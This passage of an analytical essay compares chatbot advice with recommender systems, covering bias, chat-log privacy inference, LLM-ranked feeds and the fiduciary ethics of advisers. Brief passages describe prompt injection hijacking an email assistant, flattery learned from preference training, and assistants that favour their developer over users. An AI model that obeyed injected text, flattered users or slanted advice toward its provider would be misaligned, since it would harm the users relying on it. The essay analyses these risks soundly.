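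Herlihy and colleagues call this sanitisation. A safety check of the caption alone detects nothing wrong, so the image is more likely to reach users. An encouraging chatbot might similarly turn someone's account of starving herself into praise for her discipline, though Herlihy and colleagues did not study conversations. They also warn that a generative model given an unusual combination of requirements may invent a product that meets them all. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) includes factuality among its six criteria for a trustworthy system, alongside older ones such as privacy and explainability.

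Chatbots are opaque in a different way from rankings, because they explain their suggestions. Gabriel and colleagues think these explanations can mislead by being selective. They imagine a fitness assistant that claims to work for the user's health, although its maker also designed it to keep her using the app. It could give a sound medical reason for every suggestion, so she would have little cause to look for any other reason behind it. People who see a ranking with no explanation are at least aware that they don't know why it is ordered that way.

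Recommender systems can become unfair by learning from unequal records, but a language model can make assumptions about a new user without any records. When Herlihy and colleagues asked GPT-4o for travel advice, it told a user called Ali to check that his passport was valid for six months, and told a user called Michael to organise his documents. It chose men's clothes when asked for fashion suggestions for a 25-year-old stock trader. When the researchers told the model not to mention personal characteristics, it made the opposite mistake and largely ignored what the user had asked for, expanding a search for "outfits for women 50+" into searches for timeless wardrobe staples and comfortable shoes.

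*Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces such biases to several sources that older recommender systems lacked, including the model's general training, the wording of prompts and the explanations it generates. The examples from Pinterest show that these errors can happen but are little evidence of how often they do. A chatbot's answers vary from one reply to the next, so Ali and Michael might have received different advice even if they had shared a name. Researchers would need many replies for each name to measure its effect.

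### Autonomy, identity and society

A chatbot can put its guesses about the accounts clerk into words, whereas a recommender system may put her in a group that has no name. Kirk and colleagues cite a research system that inferred people's values from single remarks. It took "I miss my mum" as evidence that the speaker valued benevolence, and a remark about forcing a daughter to sleep in her own bed as evidence of valuing power and conformity, though a parent might do that simply because they are tired.

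A wrong guess about a user's taste in films wastes an evening, but a wrong guess about her values could affect a chatbot's advice on her marriage. The chatbot may also tell her what it has guessed, which a list of recommended videos doesn't do. If she reads that she is "someone who avoids conflict", she may begin to explain her own behaviour that way. Gabriel and colleagues add that people who rely heavily on assistants may hand over important choices and come to trust themselves less.

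The fears about society also extend earlier ones about recommender systems, which select material that fits a user's views. A chatbot could go further by writing that material. Gabriel and colleagues worry that people would then lose a shared understanding of the facts. They also have the opposite worry, that people will encounter the same ideas because they all consult a few assistants.

Kirk and colleagues separate three kinds of homogenisation. A user may become more like her past self, more like other users the system classifies as similar, or more like the model's defaults. As an example of a default, they cite an early question-answering system that favoured Western and American customs when asked what a wedding looks like. A personalised model might describe the kind of wedding the user grew up with, which would reduce one kind of sameness and perhaps increase another. Predictions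 of fragmentation and sameness can both be true, of different subjects or different groups. But unless researchers say in advance where they expect each outcome, almost any result will seem to confirm the predictions.

### Privacy in conversation

The evidence that the same harms carry over is strongest for privacy. Like the companies behind recommender systems, chatbot providers collect data, can infer more from it than users meant to reveal, and have commercial uses for the data and the inferences. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* that a chat can reveal far more context than a form or a search query, and that the back-and-forth may lead people to disclose more. The clerk reveals very little by searching for "notice period", but if she asks a chatbot for advice, she has reason to mention her salary, her mortgage and what her manager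 said in March.

In a small study, *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), students tended to disclose sensitive information if they thought the chatbot needed it for a good answer. This makes privacy harder to protect than it is with film recommendations, because a streaming service can suggest a film without knowing intimate details about the viewer. People's stated preferences also don't reliably predict what they do. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) describes earlier research in which even privacy-conscious participants often disclosed sensitive information indirectly.

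Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, measured personal disclosure in ChatGPT histories donated by paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A language model found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. About a quarter of those messages concerned work or education, 19% habits and lifestyle, and 12% mood or personality. People rarely stated their age or gender outright. Their rate of disclosure stayed fairly steady for as long as they used the chatbot. People willing to donate their chats may be less guarded than most, so the share could be lower among other users.

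The researchers then removed the messages in which users described their own demographic characteristics and asked Llama 3.3, an openly available language model, to guess the characteristics of 1,057 users from the rest. They scored the guesses with a measure called F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each group it is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of people the model assigned to a group who belonged to it, and recall is the share of the group's members the model found. The model's average score, weighted by group size, was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Always guessing the largest group would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23.

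The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It tended to assume that users who discussed technical subjects were men, that those with technical skill were Western and that those who wrote fluent English were American. It correctly identified the gender of only half of the women and the age group of none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. It also got the country wrong for about half of the Pakistani users, often placing them in the United States or Britain. An advertiser using such guesses would expose some people and misdescribe others, and a female engineer, for example, could avoid exposure only because the model had taken her for a man.

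To find out whether chats reveal more than older kinds of data, Zaman and Garimella repeated the test on 212 Indian users who had also donated their Google and YouTube histories.

| Characteristic | ChatGPT messages | YouTube viewing | YouTube searches | Google searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age bracket | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Education | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Voting preference | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
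| Gender | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Income | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

Chats revealed more than viewing histories about every characteristic except religion, where the two were nearly equal. Searches revealed about as much as chats, which is evidence against the idea that conversation is uniquely revealing. The gender scores look high partly because 82% of these users were men, so always guessing "male" would score about 0.74. The comparison may also favour chats, because language models read prose well, and a recommender system that can compare millions of viewing histories might learn more from them. The test covered demographic facts, but the clerk might care much more about who reads her complaints about her manager.

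Memory may increase disclosure further. In the five-day trial of relationship advice, Akbulut and colleagues counted the pieces of personal information in people's messages. The count rose by about 0.16 per session with an ordinary chatbot and 0.25 with one that remembered earlier conversations. People in the memory group did not report more intimate conversations than the others, so they may not have noticed that they were disclosing more. The analysis was exploratory, and the difference in the average count fell just short of statistical significance.

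Companies can keep these conversations for a long time. King and colleagues read the privacy policies of six large American providers as of May 2025. All six appeared to train their models on users' chats by default, and four appeared to include children's chats. Some kept chats indefinitely. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) reports that, from September 2025, Anthropic kept chats for 30 days if users opted out of training and for up to five years if they did not, while Google's default for Gemini was 18 months. Courts can also require providers to keep chats. In May 2025 a US federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve consumers' ChatGPT conversations, including ones they had deleted.

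Requests for advice often expose someone else. The clerk cannot ask who was wrong in a quarrel without describing the other person, who has not agreed to this. *Trust No Bot* (2024) documents users revealing identifiable details about themselves and others in chats that later became part of a public research dataset. Collaborative filtering also affects people who share little, but through statistical patterns, whereas a chatbot may receive a named colleague's medical history.

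Gabriel and colleagues apply to such cases the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which holds that information should move according to the norms of the setting it came from. A patient's medical history may properly go to a doctor she has never met but not to her co-workers. They imagine an assistant arranging dinner that tells someone the restaurant must be near the clinic where the user's partner has an appointment for a suspected sexually transmitted infection. By the same standard, the clerk who willingly tells a chatbot about her burnout can reasonably object if the provider uses that information to sell her something.

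### Whether the causes match

Some of the harms attributed to recommender systems are disputed, so predictions that chatbots will cause the same harms are open to the same doubts. For example, the expectation that chatbots will create filter bubbles because recommender systems did rests on a disputed claim. Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that, in the studies available to them, recommendation algorithms changed what people saw without measurably changing their political beliefs. The later trial on X found a small shift in opinions, but not the narrowing that the filter bubble theory predicts.

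The two technologies also learn from approval in different ways. A video platform can adjust to each user as she watches. Chatbot users in practice mostly share one model, and only the prompt differs, although Kirk and colleagues pictured personalised chatbots as branches of one model, each shaped by its user's feedback. The chatbot may read that the clerk is anxious, but that does not mean it tests which phrases keep anxious people talking and reinforces the ones that work. Burr and colleagues' program, which learns to exploit people because it gets a reward for each click, is therefore a poor model of a single conversation.

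Language models learn from users' approval during training. Providers use many people's chats and ratings to build later models, and people usually rate advice before they know how it turned out. If enough of them like flattery, the next model may flatter everyone. Kirk and colleagues cite early evidence that preference training made models repeat users' opinions back to them. Learning from approval is therefore a shared cause of harm, but it mainly produces faults that all users meet. It gives less support to the fear that a model will discover one person's weaknesses.

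Akbulut and colleagues tested the effect of personalisation by comparing an ordinary chatbot with one that had a memory and one that had a profile from a questionnaire. Over five days, people came to feel closer to the chatbot and to find it more competent and useful, but personalisation made no detectable difference to these changes. It also did not make people more likely to accept impossible suggestions in a test of overreliance. In an unplanned analysis, the memory group accepted somewhat more of the plausible suggestions.

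After the first session, people with a personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice than people with the ordinary one. The memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions on how to personalise may explain the difference. The trial could have missed small effects. The researchers also told the models not to speculate about users beyond the information provided, so the trial did not test the kind of guesswork that worried Kirk and colleagues.

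Chatbots most closely resemble earlier recommender systems in how the provider's interests can shape what users are told. Chatbot companies have begun to carry advertising, and they can influence advice through training and standing instructions, much as a video platform can change the weights in its ranking. Gabriel and colleagues count an assistant as misaligned if it disproportionately favours its developer at the user's expense. That companies have a motive and a means to slant advice is good reason to check for it, but does not establish that a given piece of advice was slanted.

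The claim about a trusted voice began largely as an inference from how people respond to other people. Gabriel and colleagues say it holds if the same psychology applies to machines. The five-day trial offers some support, since by the end participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot or the one with a memory had also become less comfortable asking other people. Those whose chatbot had a detailed profile of them had not, which is the opposite of what we would expect if personalisation were the main danger.

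## The case that language models can repair the faults of recommender systems

Some researchers think language models could remove faults that earlier reforms of recommender systems left in place. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*, propose that language models should select what people see online according to what those people say they value. They object to recommender systems because these systems rely on surveillance and clicks, concentrate power, and give users little control. They do not base their case on the evidence that recommender systems cause social harm, which they consider mixed.

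### What is wrong with learning from clicks

Conventional recommender systems use recorded behaviour, such as clicks, pauses and views, to assess both posts and users. Their recommendations get much worse without a steady supply of this data, so providers have a reason to record all of it. More users produce more data, and the better recommendations that result attract more users. Lazar and colleagues argue that this loop favours very large companies and gives their owners power over what billions of people notice. Independent ranking services could in principle compete, but they have made little progress because the platforms keep the behavioural data to themselves.

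Clicks are also poor evidence of what people want. They record choices among whatever the user noticed, including choices she made when tired or angry. Lazar and colleagues contrast these revealed preferences with considered preferences, the choices she would make with enough information, better options and more self-control. The accounts clerk may watch three resignation stories at midnight and wish the next morning that she had looked at job vacancies instead. She has few ways to tell the system this besides muting a keyword or clicking differently for weeks.

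A chronological feed would end the guesswork but leave her to sort through everything herself. A language model could do the sorting for her, since it can judge whether a post fits a description without knowing who clicked on it. *Frontier AI ethics*, an earlier essay by Lazar, contrasts existing recommenders, which need fresh data about users, with language models, which draw on data already collected for training. Lazar imagines an "attention guardian" that talks with the user about her values. It could help her act on second-order preferences, which are preferences about what to want, such as a wish to be less drawn to outrage. He would let it be mildly paternalistic, provided it was open about this.

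### From a stated wish to a feed

Lazar and colleagues outline a design with four parts: a description of the user's preferences that she can read and correct, a record of what she has recently seen, a way of finding candidates, and a language model that ranks the candidates using the description and the record. Running a powerful model over everything would be expensive, so a smaller one would draw up a rough shortlist and the stronger one would rerank it.

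El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Bonsai*, built a system along these lines for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply feeds. The user describes the feed she wants in ordinary words. A language model turns this into suggested sources and a list of things to include or limit, which she can edit. The software collects recent posts from those sources, and the model scores each one from 0 to 10 for its fit with her list. Posts that score 0 drop out. The rest get points for their places in three separate orders, by relevance, recency and popularity, and a weighted sum decides the feed:

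score(post) = w₁ × relevance points + w₂ × recency points + w₃ × popularity points

The user sets the weights by choosing a preset such as "Focused" or "Trending". Suppose the clerk asks for practical help with changing jobs, three posts remain, and one measure has a weight of 0.8 while the other two have 0.1 each. The top post in each ranking gets 2 points, the next gets 1 and the last gets 0.

| Post | Relevance | Recency | Popularity | Score if relevance counts 0.8 | Score if popularity counts 0.8 |
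|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview checklist | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Salary survey | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Viral resignation story | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

In El Malki and colleagues' system, the clerk can put the checklist first, whereas on a video platform the provider sets the weights. Engagement still has some influence, because the system measures popularity by counting a repost as three likes and a reply as two. When seven people checked a sample of posts from the system's feeds, they judged 70% relevant and thought the software should have excluded 7%.

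*PILOT* (2025) describes a more cautious design, in which a language model helps users put their wishes into words but never scores a post. Users can see where each stored preference came from, and can pause, edit or remove it.

### Cost, effort and security

Lazar and colleagues admit that language models are less efficient than ranking software that engineers have refined for two decades, but they expect costs to keep falling. In mid-2025 they thought it plausible that the best models then available would run on people's devices within two years.

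They concede that their proposal requires effort from users, many of whom prefer a feed that needs no instructions, and that this problem has no easy answer. Fifteen people used Bonsai for a median of 11 days. Four worked at improving their feeds and thought the effort worthwhile, and five left theirs almost unchanged. The other six found their first feed disappointing and either gave up or built a new one. All but one were academics, and all already used Bluesky, so the general public might well have less patience.

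Part of the effort of directing a recommender system is working out what one wants. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 Americans to describe a feed. Half then wrote a second description with fuller instructions, and half answered a language model's questions about the feed's purpose, topics and tone. In the interview group, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview, 29% preferred the one based on their first description, and 23% had no preference. The fuller written instructions did not significantly improve the feeds. Conversation seems to help people work out their preferences, though participants judged the feeds only once, soon after describing them. The benefit also depends on the model asking questions, which chatbots rarely do.

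Security is a harder problem. A language model can mistake text on a web page for an instruction from its user, and attackers exploit this through prompt injection. Lazar and colleagues consider the threat serious but not clearly worse than the present situation. That is difficult to accept for an agent with wide permissions, because a hijacked email assistant could, in Lazar's own example, forward all of a user's private mail, while a hijacked feed shows her bad posts. Asking her to approve every action would be safer but much less convenient.

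### Whether stated wishes are wiser than clicks

People who can describe their ideal feed may ask for one that leaves out anyone they disagree with. Lazar and colleagues think the fear that this will worsen filter bubbles is exaggerated, because most people do not shut out opposing views even though they already can, and because anyone can instruct a language model to include a variety of views. One Bonsai user felt uneasy about writing down rules for their feed, despite believing that ordinary feeds had always created an echo chamber.

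Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested what happens when a feed is based on what users say they want to see instead of what they click on. For each of 806 American Twitter users, they collected the first ten tweets picked by the platform's algorithm and the ten latest from accounts the person followed. Participants rated whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. They liked the algorithm's choices slightly more overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. The researchers then assembled a third feed from the ten tweets that each person had rated highest.

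This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's. However, almost all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Lazar and colleagues therefore seem right that clicks misrepresent what people say they want from political content, but these stated preferences can be one-sided too.

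The test had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and the algorithm had picked half of them, so there may have been few polite tweets from the other side. When the researchers added a value of their own, by breaking ties between equally rated tweets in favour of those less hostile towards the other side, the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided.

A stated preference may also not be a considered one. If the clerk types at midnight that she wants to quit, a chatbot that takes her at her word is acting on her mood, much as the video platform did. Unlike the platform, though, the chatbot could ask about her savings, or whether she felt the same last week.

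### Individual preferences instead of an average

These proposals change the information a model has about its user. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) proposes changing how models are trained as well. Providers usually pool their raters' choices into a single reward. She points out that if 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful qualifications, training favours directness for everyone.

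The effect can be much larger than the majority. A standard reward model would set the difference between the two rewards at ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If both kinds of answer were equally likely before training, the odds of a direct answer afterwards are

(0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. With β = 1, the model answers directly 60% of the time, which matches the raters. With β = 0.1, it does so about 98% of the time, and users who share the minority's taste hardly ever get the kind of answer they prefer.

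Gârbacea also cites Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. She acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply to reward models, but infers from it that no way of pooling preferences is neutral between values.

Critics worry that a model that learns a person's tastes and weaknesses could manipulate them. Gârbacea replies that forcing everyone to use a system built for the majority "is also a form of manipulation", which works by making people alike. She concludes that providers should ask how to influence users responsibly, since they cannot avoid influencing them.

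Gârbacea is right that uniform advice also influences people. A model that tells every unhappy employee to stay in their job could affect far more people than any single adviser. But Susser and colleagues define manipulation as covertly exploiting a vulnerability, and a model with no information about a user cannot target hers. Uniform advice is also easier to check, because a researcher can put the same question to the model and get roughly the answer everyone else gets. Gârbacea's reply therefore shows that both uniform and personalised advice need justifying, but not that they are equally dangerous. She also describes a danger specific to personalisation, in which a system gradually changes what a user wants and then appears to serve the user's wishes.

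Her remedy is "bounded personalisation". Models could freely adapt their tone, length and level of detail. They could adapt to the user on questions of value only with safeguards such as openness and user control, and facts and safety information would be the same for everyone. These limits work well when a model is explaining a notice period, but most advice about jobs and relationships involves questions of value, where the safeguards are the only protection. Adapting tone can also do harm, since an upbeat reply might persuade someone to quit a job when the same facts in a flat tone would not.

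Gârbacea says that refusing to personalise is certain to have drawbacks and that the risks of personalising are manageable. The evidence doesn't support that much confidence. Akbulut and colleagues' trial detected no gain in usefulness from personalisation, so the benefit is uncertain, as well as the harm.

### How the advice compares with people's

Much of this argument depends on the quality of language models' advice. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When AI Gives Advice*, through two studies with 210 raters in total. They took 50 requests for help from a Reddit forum about self-discipline. For each request, they collected the top-voted reply, another highly rated reply, and answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.

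In the first study, 161 raters judged the replies without knowing who or what had written them. They scored each reply from 1 to 7 on whether it was likely to work, clear and thorough, supportive, suited to the person's situation, and aimed more at pleasing than at being objective. They also said whether they would ask the same source again. Then they ranked the four replies, once for overall effectiveness and once for benefit over several months.

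Raters preferred the answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 to both human replies, and the gap widened when they considered the long term. They often recognised the models' answers as AI-generated but still preferred them. GPT-4o did slightly better than the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, so a more capable model is not necessarily a better adviser.

In the second study, 49 raters compared edited versions of the top Reddit replies and of GPT-4o's answers. Reddit replies that a language model had revised on its own ranked first for overall effectiveness, and GPT-4o answers revised the same way ranked first for long-term benefit. Length may explain some of this. The model's revisions lengthened the average Reddit reply from 113 words to 317, while a version that followed raters' suggestions stayed at about 120 words and ranked last on both measures.

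The raters whom Kumar and colleagues call experts were online workers who reported jobs such as teaching, human resources, counselling or personal training. They judged how good the advice looked. Nobody followed it, and the people who had asked for help did not rate it. The forum's users had already decided that they needed to change, so their requests offered little chance to test whether a model would tell someone an unwelcome truth about a quarrel.

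### People with no other adviser

A fair assessment of a chatbot's advice depends on what help the person would otherwise have. If the clerk has a union representative and a friend in human resources, a mediocre answer from a chatbot adds little. The same answer could greatly help a night-shift worker who cannot afford a lawyer and does not know that a contract may set a notice period. Kumar and colleagues note that online peer support is often slow and that many people have limited access to mental health professionals. A chatbot replies immediately, at any hour. Gârbacea adds that it could adapt medical explanations to a patient's level of literacy, or financial guidance to someone's circumstances.

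The Reddit comparison included only posts that had received substantial replies, so it left out anyone who asked for help and got no answer. Those people would probably benefit most.

Someone with no other adviser will also find it hard to notice a mistake. Some of the people in the Uswitch poll who had acted on a chatbot's advice without a second opinion may have had nobody else to ask. For them, the value of access depends heavily on how good the advice is in the field concerned, and a wrong answer about a pension, stated confidently, could leave them worse off than no answer. Kumar and colleagues also worry that people will stop turning to each other, and suggest that chatbots should encourage contact with other people where appropriate.

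### Whose agent the model is

Lazar and colleagues describe what language models make possible, but companies may build something different. A language model can rank posts without a record of anyone's clicks, but its provider can still collect data. Given the default data practices that King and colleagues describe, a company that used to store records of people's clicks may now store what they tell its model in confidence.

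In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) contrast a lawyer, who represents one client, with a matchmaker, who goes between two parties and may profit from both. They expect most AI agents to resemble a self-interested matchmaker, because the companies that dominate the internet already have the users and the data, and have large investments to recover. They think newer companies such as OpenAI want to replace these platforms and keep the same business model.

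An agent of this kind could recommend the laptop whose seller pays the provider. A user who had stopped comparing shops would be unlikely to notice. She would also find it hard to switch to a rival, whose agent would have no information about her. Kapoor and colleagues predict that such an agent could influence individuals far more than targeted advertising does, because it would have the kind of knowledge about them that a close friend might. Trials of personalised chatbots so far give this prediction little support.

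They would prefer "agent advocates", which act only for the user and run on her own device or in an encrypted private cloud. They call for public access to computing power and to capable models that no platform owns, common technical standards, and rules to stop platforms from shutting out competitors. Such an agent could still flatter the clerk, because controlling software does not guarantee good advice from it. Someone would also have to pay for it. Advertising can fund free advice, and the people with no other adviser are often the least able to pay for an independent one.

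## The case that advice needs the ethics of an adviser

The writers discussed so far compare chatbots with recommender systems, whether they expect chatbots to repeat the harms of those systems or to cure them. Others think this comparison leaves out the main feature of advice, which is that somebody gives it to somebody else. They see the accounts clerk who asks whether to quit as something like a client or a patient, and start from what people in that position can reasonably expect.

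### What an adviser does

Hinchman (2005), in *Advising as Inviting to Trust*, asks how one person can give another a reason to act. People can do this with threats or flattery, but also with advice, which Hinchman understands as an invitation to trust the adviser about what to do. If a union representative tells the clerk to wait until June, the clerk has a reason to wait even before she hears the explanation, because the representative knows the employer and is on her side.

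Hinchman thinks people can reasonably accept such an invitation without a background check if they have some evidence that the adviser's motives are not purely selfish and no good evidence that she is untrustworthy. A trustworthy adviser cares about the person and is competent to judge what is good for him. She needs both qualities, since parents often care enormously about their grown-up children and still misjudge what they need.

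A page of videos about resigning makes no such invitation. The people in the videos may be advising their viewers, but nobody has told the clerk what she should do. A chatbot's reply does read like an invitation, and some of Hinchman's warning signs about human advisers fit it rather well. One is advice from a near-stranger that presumes close knowledge of your daily life, though this is harder to judge when a chatbot has memory, because it may really have the details that its familiar tone implies. Another is being too willing to advise, and a chatbot will advise anyone about almost anything at any hour. Hinchman gives the example of a local eccentric who spent weekend afternoons on a park bench under a sign that read "Free Advice", and says that eccentricity and overwillingness usually count against trusting someone.

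In *Thinking Together*, Habgood-Coote (2024) argues that in advice, two people think about a problem as if they shared it, while the problem and the decision still belong to one of them. He objects to the picture of an ignorant person deferring to a wise adviser. The adviser may ask questions or point something out without recommending anything. In his example, Hannah draws up a marathon plan for Tariq, then starts phoning him early in the morning to get him out of bed. When she starts phoning, she has stopped advising him and taken on a joint project he never agreed to.

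This account is more favorable to chatbots, because someone can help with a problem without knowing more than the person who has it. It also suggests that oracle use, in which people ask a chatbot for the decision itself, fails to treat the problem as shared. A chatbot that asked the clerk about her savings would be closer to Habgood-Coote's adviser than one that told her to quit, though it is debatable whether software can treat a problem as shared.

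Questions about who was wrong in a quarrel raise a further difficulty. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) discusses why it seems fine to trust a friend on whether animals can suffer, but odd to accept the friend's bare word that eating them is wrong. Hills explains that morality calls for understanding as well as true beliefs. Someone with moral understanding can explain in her own words why an act was wrong and apply the reasons to similar cases. She develops this ability mostly through practice, which includes weighing other people's advice but not simply adopting their verdicts.

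Hills accepts that some people should defer. She discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. He should have believed the women who told him that certain men were sexist. Peter had good grounds to rely on those women, who could see what he missed, but a chatbot judging the clerk's quarrel has only her account of it. The chatbot will usually give reasons, which the clerk could weigh, but *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) suggests that people may be swayed even when it gives none.

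### Standing behind an answer

An adviser also answers for what she says. If the union representative gets the notice period wrong, the clerk can go back and complain, and the representative owes the clerk an explanation and probably an apology. Chatbots can do some of this. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, observe that chatbots defend their statements, explain them and retract them when challenged, though imperfectly.

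The philosophers Butlin and Viebahn reply that a speaker must have something to lose. People can stop believing a chatbot, but this doesn't harm it, because it has no interests. Williams and Bayne take a middle position, which they call proto-assertion. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks about her day has some of the abilities that a full statement requires, but only partly. They think chatbots are similar, with a different mix of abilities.

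*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) argues that making a claim means taking responsibility for it, which a machine cannot do, and that a machine's output therefore gives nobody a reason to believe or do anything unless a person vouches for it. The paper borrows Robert Brandom's example of a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. An observer may learn to rely on the parrot, but if it is wrong, the observer is responsible for having relied on it.

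A good record can therefore still justify relying on a machine, as long as somebody can check that record. Researchers can test whether a chatbot states notice periods correctly, but neither they nor the clerk can easily test whether it was right to tell her to quit. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes such advice as a credence good, meaning that buyers cannot observe its quality. They have to go by signs such as fluent language and a confident tone, which are the signs a language model produces most easily.

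In practice, the adviser's job is split between the chatbot and its provider. The chatbot can ask questions, give reasons and correct itself. Only the provider can test the model before release, keep what users say confidential, disclose who is paying, or compensate someone. The provider could also take responsibility for a conversation, but it may never read it. Even an apology seems to need more than the right words, and Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue in *Beyond bullshit* that chatbots are not the kind of agent that can make one.

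### Advice on a pension

Suppose a 65-year-old man has a pension from a former employer. It will pay him £6,000 a year for life, rising with prices, and half of that to his wife if he dies first. The scheme offers him £110,000 to give it up, and he asks a chatbot whether to accept.

If he invests the money and it only keeps pace with inflation after charges, he can draw £6,000 a year for about 18 years, until he is 83. If it beats inflation by 2% a year, it will last about 23 years. He should probably refuse if he is healthy and has a younger wife, but he might do well to accept if he has a serious heart condition and no wife. A competent adviser would therefore ask about his health, his family and his other income before recommending anything.

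| Duty | What a good adviser does | Does a ranked list of pension videos raise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Finds out the facts that decide his case | Only in part: the videos should be accurate and relevant |
| Candour | Tells him the offer is poor, even if he hopes to hear otherwise | No: the list makes no statement about his case |
| Loyalty | Recommends what suits him, even if she earns less | Yes: the provider could favour profitable videos |
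| Disclosure of conflicts | Tells him who pays her and for what | Yes: some results may be advertisements |
| Confidentiality | Keeps his heart condition to herself | Yes: his searches may reveal it |
| Referral | Sends him to a specialist when the case is beyond her | No: he chooses whom to listen to |

Loyalty, disclosure and confidentiality are familiar from the ethics of recommender systems, but candour, referral and the duty to find out about a person's case are largely new to it, because they arise when someone undertakes to tell that person what they should do.

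Referral is easy to do badly. A chatbot that ends every answer with "consult a professional" protects its provider but gives the user little help. A man considering a pension transfer would be better served by hearing that he needs a pension transfer specialist, what to ask, and that he should sign nothing before then. If a man asks whether the pain in his chest is indigestion, the right referral may be to an ambulance, with no further conversation.

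### Making the provider the adviser

Doctors, lawyers and some financial advisers have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully in the interest of someone who depends on them. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed extending this duty to digital companies as "information fiduciaries". As Khan and Pozen (2019) summarise the proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, companies such as Facebook and Google would owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. Balkin was concerned mainly with what companies do with personal data, and his proposal predates the problem of companies whose software gives advice.

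In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) call an AI system loyal to the degree that its designers minimise and reveal conflicts of interest and make it put the user's interests first. They doubt that disclosure is enough, because companies either bury notices in their terms of use or show so many that people dismiss them. They would instead change how companies earn money. A company that earns money from people using its assistant, and not from what the assistant recommends, has no reason to recommend a particular laptop. It could charge a subscription or include the assistant in the price of a phone. They also suggest that software could be more loyal than a doctor, since it has no salary or pride of its own.

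If users pay by subscription, the company has no reason to push laptops, but it still needs them to renew, and flattery may help. Aguirre and colleagues also prefer that the system learn users' values from their revealed preferences, so an assistant could end up serving whatever mood the clerk is in at midnight. Aguirre and colleagues admit that a user's "best interest" is hard to define, particularly if her interests conflict with each other or with someone else's.

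Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, develops the idea for chatbots that people use over a long period. The duties fall on whichever company controls the training, memory and monitoring. What creates them is an undertaking, which the company makes by designing a system that presents itself as acting for the user and invites her to rely on it. Lange lists four duties:

- Loyalty forbids the company to put its own interests above the user's.
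- Care requires competent judgement, and an effort to find out what that judgement needs.
- Good faith limits the purposes for which the company may change the system.
- Candour requires it to tell users what they need to know to protect themselves.

A provider breaches its duty of loyalty if it lets its interest in keeping users shape the model at their expense, even if nobody comes to harm. Similarly, a trustee who invests trust money in a venture she profits from breaches her duty even if the venture succeeds. The duty of care requires the provider to look for damage that builds up over months and that no user would notice in a single conversation. Lange acknowledges that this gives the provider more power over users, because it has to observe them more closely. Closer observation is also in tension with the duty of confidentiality.

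The most surprising duty is good faith. Lange imagines a company that makes its assistant challenge users more often, sincerely believes this is good for them, and announces the change in advance. The company may still wrong people who had set up the assistant to work differently, because they never authorised it to decide what was good for them. Yet Lange also holds that flattery breaches candour and that the optimisation behind it breaches loyalty. A company that makes its model less flattering could therefore be repairing a breach or imposing its own view of the good life, and it may be hard to tell which. Lange proposes reviewing such changes more strictly and, where possible, leaving users a choice.

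### Users and shareholders

Balkin's proposal was popular for a while. According to the Open Markets Institute's *"Information Fiduciaries" Idea Won't Fix Platform Monopolies*, a group of Democratic senators drew on it for a bill, and Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, appeared to endorse it.

Khan and Pozen's best-known objection to the information fiduciary proposal is that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders. They argue that the proposal would solve at most a small fraction of the problems with online platforms, and that it might do so "only by undercutting directors' duties to shareholders" (quoted in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, 2021). Piety, in *Radical Skepticism About Information Fiduciaries*, agrees that the proposal's supporters are vague about how to reconcile it with those duties.

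One reply is that many companies already have both duties. A firm that manages pensions can have shareholders and still owe loyalty to its clients, and its directors must pursue profit within that limit, as they do within any other law. This seems a good answer to the claim that the duties are incompatible in principle. It is less convincing for a free chatbot that carries advertising, because advertisers pay the company for its users' attention, whereas a pension firm's clients pay it to look after their money.

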